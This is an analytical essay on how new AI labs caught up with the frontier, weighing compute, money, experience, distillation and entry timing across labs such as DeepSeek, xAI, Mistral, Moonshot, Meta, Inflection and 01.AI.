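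R1 is the most obvious counterexample. By Epoch AI's own rough estimates, DeepSeek almost caught up with o1 in four months, using a tenth of o1's training compute. Epoch AI regards reasoning models as an exception because they brought an unusually large gain in efficiency, which many labs were learning to use at the same time. That is plausible, but similar gains may give followers other chances to catch up.

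Small advantages also multiply. Suppose distillation makes a follower four times as efficient, and copying gives it a further 1.5-fold gain relative to the leader. A tenfold gap then shrinks to about 1.7-fold. Epoch AI has little evidence on how much more copying helps followers than leaders, so its conclusion depends heavily on the premise that copying helps both almost equally.

The argument also concerns competition for first place. A lab that only wants to come within six months of the frontier can aim at models the leaders have already released, which take less compute to match than the newest one. Chinese labs' roughly constant lag fits this. Epoch AI attributes the steady lag mainly to a compute gap that hasn't changed much, and expects little narrowing over the next two or three years. Tang Jie, Zhipu's co-founder, has said the gap in ability may be widening.

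### Evidence since April 2026

Kimi K3 came out three months after Epoch AI's article and was 4.4 months behind the frontier by release date. Moonshot had come close without catching up, as the argument would predict. K3 was strongest in coding, one of the skills that Moonshot had allegedly tried to extract from Claude. That fits the accusation, but Moonshot could also have improved K3's coding through its own reinforcement learning, since a program can check the answers.

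Magic's fiftyfold saving in pretraining compute, reported later in 2026, is harder to reconcile with the third premise. If the advantage lasts through post-training, a small lab has found a saving much larger than tenfold. That saving would narrow the gap with the leaders only if they didn't already have something similar and couldn't soon copy it.

Two companies have tried to build models without using other labs' outputs. Microsoft AI (2026) trained MAI-Thinking-1 without distilling any outside company's model and reports that the model is competitive with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 on a wide range of tests. According to 黄天媛, Reflection said it trained Beam independently from pretraining onward, with no distillation.

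*Reflection’s first open-weight model, Beam, aims at China’s GLM-5.2* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Reflection pretrained Beam in under four weeks on 6,144 Nvidia GB300 chips. When Reflection gave Beam web access during training, it learned to send questions to other labs' models. This made Beam less independent of those models, though it isn't distillation in the usual sense.

Reflection's Beam and Thinking Machines' Inkling were about equally far behind the frontier at release. Thinking Machines pretrained Inkling independently but then used synthetic data, and Sequoia Capital cites Inkling as an example of Western labs learning from Chinese models. Reflection avoided distillation and didn't end up obviously further behind. But one pair of models can't show how much distillation helps, particularly since Reflection did far more reinforcement learning than Thinking Machines.

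Zhipu may soon provide a better test. A source blamed the delay of its GLM-5.5 partly on American labs' new defences against distillation, although Anthropic's February accusation didn't include Zhipu. Denain and Wu mention another hint, Andon Labs' finding that GLM-5 often identifies itself as Claude, but give it little weight because a model can learn to do this from AI-written text on the web.

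## What separated fast entrants from slow ones

Meta's new lab took about 10 months to build a near-frontier model. Mistral, xAI and DeepSeek took 15 to 21 months, Moonshot took almost three years, and Zhipu took 41 months even counting only from ChatGPT's release. At least six causes could explain these differences, and several of them applied to most labs.

### What each cause predicts

| Possible cause | What it predicts | A case that doesn't fit |
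|---|---|---|
| Early access to chips | Labs that start with a large cluster arrive first | Mistral had to rent its chips and took 15 months |
| Total money | The labs that raise the most arrive first | Moonshot raised over $1 billion and arrived a year after DeepSeek, which had no outside investors |
| An experienced team | Veterans are faster than beginners | DeepSeek hired mainly recent graduates and took 20 months |
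| Undivided attention to models | Labs with no other business arrive first | Safe Superintelligence has no other business and has released nothing |
| Date of entry | Labs that start late take longer, because the frontier now moves faster | Meta restarted in 2025 and took 10 months |
| Learning from others | Labs that start late take less time, because they can copy more | Thinking Machines started in 2025 and was 11 months behind after 17 months |

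Every cause has an exception, so none can be the whole explanation, but any of them could still contribute, because a lab that lacks one advantage may make up for it with another. The last two causes would also affect a late starter in opposite ways, so each could hide the other's effect.

The causes also affect one another, because money buys chips and both attract experienced staff. Korinek and Vipra (2024), in *Concentrating Intelligence*, an economic study of the market for AI models, point out that skilled people prefer employers with plenty of chips. New labs often have to pay extra to hire them from the leaders.

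Money is also partly a result of speed. Mistral raised its second and third rounds after releasing models that people liked, and DeepSeek took no outside money until 2026. A fair test of whether money makes labs faster would count only the money a lab had before its first near-frontier model.

### Three pairs of labs

Because there are so few labs, it helps to compare two that were alike in most ways. If both took about as long to build a near-frontier model despite a difference between them, that difference can't have been essential. Any of their differences could be the reason if one took much longer.

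| Pair | Alike in | Different in | Months to first near-frontier model |
|---|---|---|---|
| xAI and DeepSeek | start date, early access to chips, attention to models | money, size of training runs, experience | 17 or 21, and 20 |
| DeepSeek and Moonshot | start date, country, published methods | chips at the start, attention to models, source of money | 20, and 33 or 34 |
| Meta's new lab and Thinking Machines | published methods, roughly the start date | chips, money, existing staff, aims | 10, and not by August 2026 |

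xAI and DeepSeek began about a month apart. In early 2025, Grok 3 and R1 had almost equal scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), despite the hundredfold difference in training compute. xAI had hired veterans and DeepSeek mostly beginners. So neither a huge training run nor a team of veterans was necessary.

Korinek and Vipra drew a different lesson from xAI, that the market was open to anyone willing to spend enough. They cited the lab's rise within 17 months of its founding. In November 2024, Grok-2 had put xAI third among all labs in a ranking by users' votes. A month later, DeepSeek-V3 showed that a lab could also build a near-frontier model with a much cheaper training run.

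DeepSeek and xAI both started in spring 2023, had thousands of chips early on and worked mainly on models. Any of these could explain why both were quick, and comparing the two labs can't show which mattered. The comparison also doesn't show that compute is useless, because DeepSeek may have used better methods to make up for having fewer chips, and Epoch AI thinks Grok 3 and Grok 4 were probably inefficient for their size.

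Later models from the same two labs are mixed evidence on whether spending more helped. In mid-2025, xAI's spending seemed to be helping. Grok 4 was 2.8 months behind the frontier and DeepSeek's updated R1 was 5.3 months behind, though by Epoch AI's rough estimate Grok 4 had taken about 125 times as much training compute. But the two labs were level again in April 2026, three years after they started. Grok 4.3 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro came out a week apart with scores of 148.9 and 149.7, and both were more than eight months behind the frontier.

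DeepSeek and Moonshot also started at about the same time, in the same country and under the same American export rules. Total funding poorly explains the difference in their speed. DeepSeek's parent fund, High-Flyer, had spent under $200 million on its two clusters, while Moonshot had over $1 billion by February 2024, ten months before DeepSeek-V3 was released.

The comparison between DeepSeek and Moonshot supports both early chips and undivided attention as explanations, but it can't separate their effects because DeepSeek got both from High-Flyer. The fund had bought the chips before the export ban, and it financed the lab, so DeepSeek didn't need customers. Moonshot had to find investors and then users, so it needed a chatbot and an advertising budget. A lab with DeepSeek's chips and Moonshot's investors would separate the two effects, but there is no clear example.

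Meta's restart and Thinking Machines began about four months apart and had nearly the same published methods available, but only Meta came near the frontier. The obvious difference is resources, which fits the warning in Axios' *Big-name AI founders could hit a wall* (November 2025) that star founders, including Mira Murati and Ilya Sutskever, would still need huge sums for chips and data centres.

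But Meta also had staff who had run large training jobs, and it wanted to match the leaders, while Thinking Machines was building models for customers to adapt. Comparing the two supports the view that resources in general help, but doesn't show whether chips, cash, existing staff or different aims explain the difference in speed.

Compute alone was not enough for Meta. It already had plenty of chips when Llama 4 disappointed in April 2025, and it caught up only after replacing its team and methods. But Meta spent heavily on the new team, so money may have mattered even at a company that was already rich.

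The pairs can't show the effect of the date of entry, because the two labs in each pair started at nearly the same time. They also can't isolate the effect of learning from others. DeepSeek and Moonshot could read the same papers in 2024, so the papers can't explain why DeepSeek was ahead that year, though they may explain why Moonshot and Zhipu both sped up in 2025. Comparing the labs of 2023 with those of 2025 doesn't separate the effect of entry date from that of learning from others, because the frontier sped up and published methods improved over the same period.

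### Inflection, 01.AI and Adept

Some labs set out to build leading models and then stopped. Inflection AI, which made the chatbot Pi, came close before it did. *Inflection-2.5*, published on 7 March 2024, reported that the company's new model had reached over 94% of GPT-4's average performance with 40% of the training compute. Based on Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4, 40% would be about 8.4 × 10^24 operations, or two and a half times what DeepSeek-V3 took.

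Inflection ran these tests itself. The Decoder's *AI startup Inflection's new LLM closes in on GPT-4* noted that the model came close to GPT-4 on MMLU using a more complex style of prompt. The 40% figure is also uncertain, because OpenAI never published GPT-4's training compute. Willison (2024) noted this, but said that if the claim held, Inflection-2.5 was in the same class as GPT-4, Mistral Large and two others.

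Twelve days after the release, Microsoft announced that it had hired Inflection's co-founders and most of its 70 staff. It also agreed to pay Inflection $650 million, mostly to license its software, according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft to Pay Inflection AI $650 Million After Scooping Up Most of Staff* (2024). Robison (2024) reported in Fortune that Inflection had been worth $4 billion. That March, an outsider would have had little reason to expect that Mistral, rather than Inflection, would carry on. Mistral raised about €600 million more in June and came near the frontier in July.

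01.AI, which the computer scientist Kai-Fu Lee founded in Beijing in spring 2023, may also have been a fast entrant. Its later models have no ECI scores, but Korinek and Vipra named it among the labs that ranked very close to the top four by users' votes in November 2024, when it was 18 to 20 months old. Votes are weaker evidence than the ECI because they measure how much people like a chatbot's answers.

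By then Lee had given up on very large models. In Wallstreetcn's *In conversation with Kai-Fu Lee* (2025), he said that his company, 01.AI, had dropped its largest planned model, Yi-X-Large, in May or June 2024. Its predecessor, Yi-Large, had turned out to be neither fast nor cheap. Lee put the cost of running 5,000 to 10,000 chips at $200 million to $300 million a year, which is up to about 20 times 01.AI's 2024 revenue of a little over $14 million.

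01.AI released a smaller and faster model, Yi-Lightning, in October 2024. In December it dismissed all its pretraining and computing infrastructure staff, according to a Chinese report cited in TechNode's *01.AI refutes rumors of selling teams to Alibaba* (2025). Alibaba then offered them jobs. Kai-Fu Lee denied selling the teams and said he had kept a small one. He argued in KrASIA's *Kai-Fu Lee sets the record straight on 01.AI’s pivot* that only technology giants could afford to train the largest models.

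DeepSeek released R1 two weeks later. 01.AI stopped training its own large models and built on DeepSeek's instead, according to The Decoder's *Kai-Fu Lee says OpenAI's Sam Altman probably not sleeping well*. That March, Lee predicted that DeepSeek, Alibaba and ByteDance would eventually dominate the Chinese market (Bloomberg, *AI Pioneer Sees Handful of Models Surviving US, China Shakeout*, 2025). He may still be right about the market, but Moonshot came near the frontier ten months after his prediction.

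01.AI may have had both a supply of chips like DeepSeek's and investors like Moonshot's. Fortune (2024) reported that it had stockpiled Nvidia chips before the export ban. But Lee told the Chinese news site 36Kr, in the interview that KrASIA translated, that the company owned no GPUs and trained its models through cloud services. Unless someone reconciles the two accounts, we can't tell from 01.AI whether chips or undivided attention mattered more.

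Adept, an American start-up, wanted to build general-purpose models and agents that use office software. It raised $350 million in 2023, but its co-founders left for Amazon in June 2024, according to GeekWire's *Amazon hires founders from well-funded enterprise AI startup Adept*. The company said that continuing with its own large models would have meant "spending significant attention on fundraising" (AWSInsider, *Amazon Snags Adept Execs*, 2024). Adept is the weakest of the three cases because it never had a model close to GPT-4.

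### How leaving them out biases the answer

Four of six labs founded in 2023 came near the frontier within three years: xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek and Moonshot. The other two, 01.AI and Baichuan, did not. Including StepFun, which has no scored models, could make it four out of seven.

Marketing researchers found a similar bias in studies of pioneers, the companies first to sell a new product. Earlier studies had mostly surveyed companies that still existed, and found that pioneers held about 30% of their markets. In *Pioneer Advantage*, Golder and Tellis (1993) used old magazines and books to find out who had really been first in each market. They found that 47% of pioneers had failed. Pioneers' average market share was 19% among the survivors and 10% when the failures were counted as zero.

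Including the labs that failed makes founders' experience look less decisive and money more important. Inflection and Adept both failed despite having experienced founders. Adept and 01.AI both gave the cost of large models as a reason for stopping, and Korinek and Vipra think rising costs played an important part in the deals that ended Inflection's and Adept's independent work.

Studying only survivors can also make two unrelated advantages seem negatively correlated. *Market Entry*, a guide to marketing research, explains how this happens when survival depends on both order of entry and quality. The same would apply to money and efficiency. Suppose 100 labs start, 50 of them have a rich backer, and half of each group are unusually efficient. A lab survives if it has either advantage. Half of the 50 survivors with a rich backer are efficient, but all 25 survivors without one are, because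 the inefficient ones failed. Someone who looked only at survivors could wrongly conclude that having a rich backer makes labs less efficient.

The contrast between xAI and DeepSeek could partly be a selection effect. A lab with DeepSeek's budget but ordinary researchers would probably have attracted too little attention for anyone to compare it with xAI.

### What economists expected

*Old Moats for New Models*, by the economists Azoulay, Krieger and Nagaraj, applied research on late entry in other industries to AI. They argued that patents and secrecy would not keep newcomers out for long. They expected the leaders to stay ahead by controlling what a company needs besides knowledge, such as computing power, private data and the information that comes from having many users. Newcomers would mostly have to build applications on the leaders' models.

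Mistral, xAI, DeepSeek and Moonshot all built their own near-frontier models, while 01.AI ended up building applications on another company's models and Adept gave up its general-purpose models to concentrate on agents. DeepSeek, the offshoot of a hedge fund, published the design Moonshot used, although Azoulay and colleagues thought the best hope for open models was a "rogue" technology giant, probably Meta.

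*The Case Against Preemptive Antitrust in the Generative Artificial Intelligence Ecosystem* takes the opposite view, that technically competitive entrants can generally get money, chips and cloud services. But a lab usually needs money before it can show that it is competitive. Mistral raised €105 million within weeks of its founding because investors trusted its founders' record. Liang Wenfeng had no such record in language models, and his talks with investors in 2023 did not lead to funding. Experience may therefore speed up a lab partly by helping it raise money, which is another reason the two causes are hard to separate.

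Research on national industries adds the idea of a window of opportunity. *Catch-up cycles and changes in industrial leadership* (Lee and Malerba, 2017) examines six industries, from mobile phones to wine, in which latecomers overtook the leaders. New technology or a change in demand or public policy can open a window, and the result depends on how companies respond.

Reasoning models fit this description well. DeepSeek and Moonshot followed OpenAI within about four months and Mistral within nine, while 01.AI was giving up most of its pretraining team. But the idea is easier to apply in hindsight than in advance, and it doesn't explain why DeepSeek was ready and Mistral was not.

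*The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025) describes a customer choosing between an established company's model and a newcomer's. In its theory, the more the established company has published, the cheaper the newcomer's model is to adapt. The established company's advantage grows with how much customers used its model earlier and how much they learned from using it. The theory is about customers rather than training, but it suggests that even a lab that catches up technically may struggle to win customers.

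### Does compute decide who catches up?

The most common explanation is that compute decides which labs catch up. The argument has four steps:

1. How good a model is depends on how much compute the lab uses and how efficiently it uses it.
2. Efficient methods spread quickly, so labs differ much less in efficiency than in compute.
3. A lab can't quickly get more compute than its money and the export rules allow.
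4. Therefore labs with enough compute catch up, and labs without it don't.

Epoch AI defends a cautious version, in which compute is the biggest factor in competing at the frontier and efficiency matters less.

DeepSeek is the main problem for step 2. If Grok 3 and R1 were about equally good, DeepSeek must have used its training compute about a hundred times as efficiently as xAI did. Training compute is arguably the wrong measure, because DeepSeek could also run experiments on thousands of its parent's chips, but total research compute doesn't put the labs in the right order either. In the year to June 2025, Zhipu spent enough to rent about 12,000 GPUs, and its model that September was still more than nine months behind.

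DeepSeek's later record fits the claim better. The lab fell further behind after R1 and complained of a chip shortage. But xAI, which had far more chips, was just as far behind in April 2026.

Some well-funded labs were slow, which is a problem for step 4. Meta, for example, fell more than 19 months behind despite its chips. The usual reply, that compute is necessary but not sufficient, is plausible but weaker than the original claim. It could explain why 01.AI and Adept stopped, but not why labs with enough compute took such different amounts of time.

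It is also hard to say how much training compute a lab needs to build a near-frontier model. Among near-frontier models with a published estimate, DeepSeek-V3 used the least, at 3.3 × 10^24 operations. Thinking Machines' Inkling used over three times as much but was not near-frontier, because the frontier had advanced.

Compute may matter more for a lab founded in 2027 than it did for one founded in 2023. Epoch AI expects leading labs to gain more and more from using their best models in their own research, and Korinek and Vipra describe the same feedback loop. If this loop becomes strong, the labs with the most compute will also become the most efficient, because they can run more copies of better models. Methods would then no longer spread fast enough for followers to keep up.

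### Why statistics can't settle it

Researchers usually separate several causes with a regression, which estimates how much each one adds to or subtracts from the time a lab needs. Only six labs have a measured time: Meta, Mistral, xAI, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu. A regression with six causes has to estimate seven numbers, one for each cause and one for the starting level, so countless different answers would fit the six measurements perfectly.

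The labs that haven't yet built a near-frontier model add a little information. Thinking Machines, for instance, needs more than 17 months. Statistical methods can handle such incomplete times, but they also require many more than the six labs that have succeeded. Those six aren't independent, either. Moonshot based Kimi K2 on DeepSeek's design, so Moonshot might have taken even longer if DeepSeek had been slower or had kept its methods secret.

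With so few labs, a meaningless trait can easily look like a cause. Suppose someone checks six traits that have nothing to do with speed, each of which two of the six labs happen to have. There are 15 ways to pick two labs out of six, so each trait has a one in 15 chance of picking out Moonshot and Zhipu, the two slowest. The chance that at least one of the six traits does so is

1 − (14/15)^6 ≈ 34%.

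One such trait really exists, since Moonshot and Zhipu are the only two of the six with headquarters in Beijing.

A handful of cases can still rule out some explanations, because one counterexample is enough to refute a general claim. DeepSeek shows that a lab could do without veterans or outside investors, and Meta before its restart shows that money and chips don't guarantee success.

Early access to chips is harder to rule out as a reason some labs were faster. All four labs that took less than two years seem to have had access to thousands of modern chips by the time they got near the frontier. This is clear for xAI, DeepSeek and Meta. Mistral hasn't said how many chips it rented, but the estimated training compute of Mistral Large 2 would have taken nearly 8,000 H100s three months.
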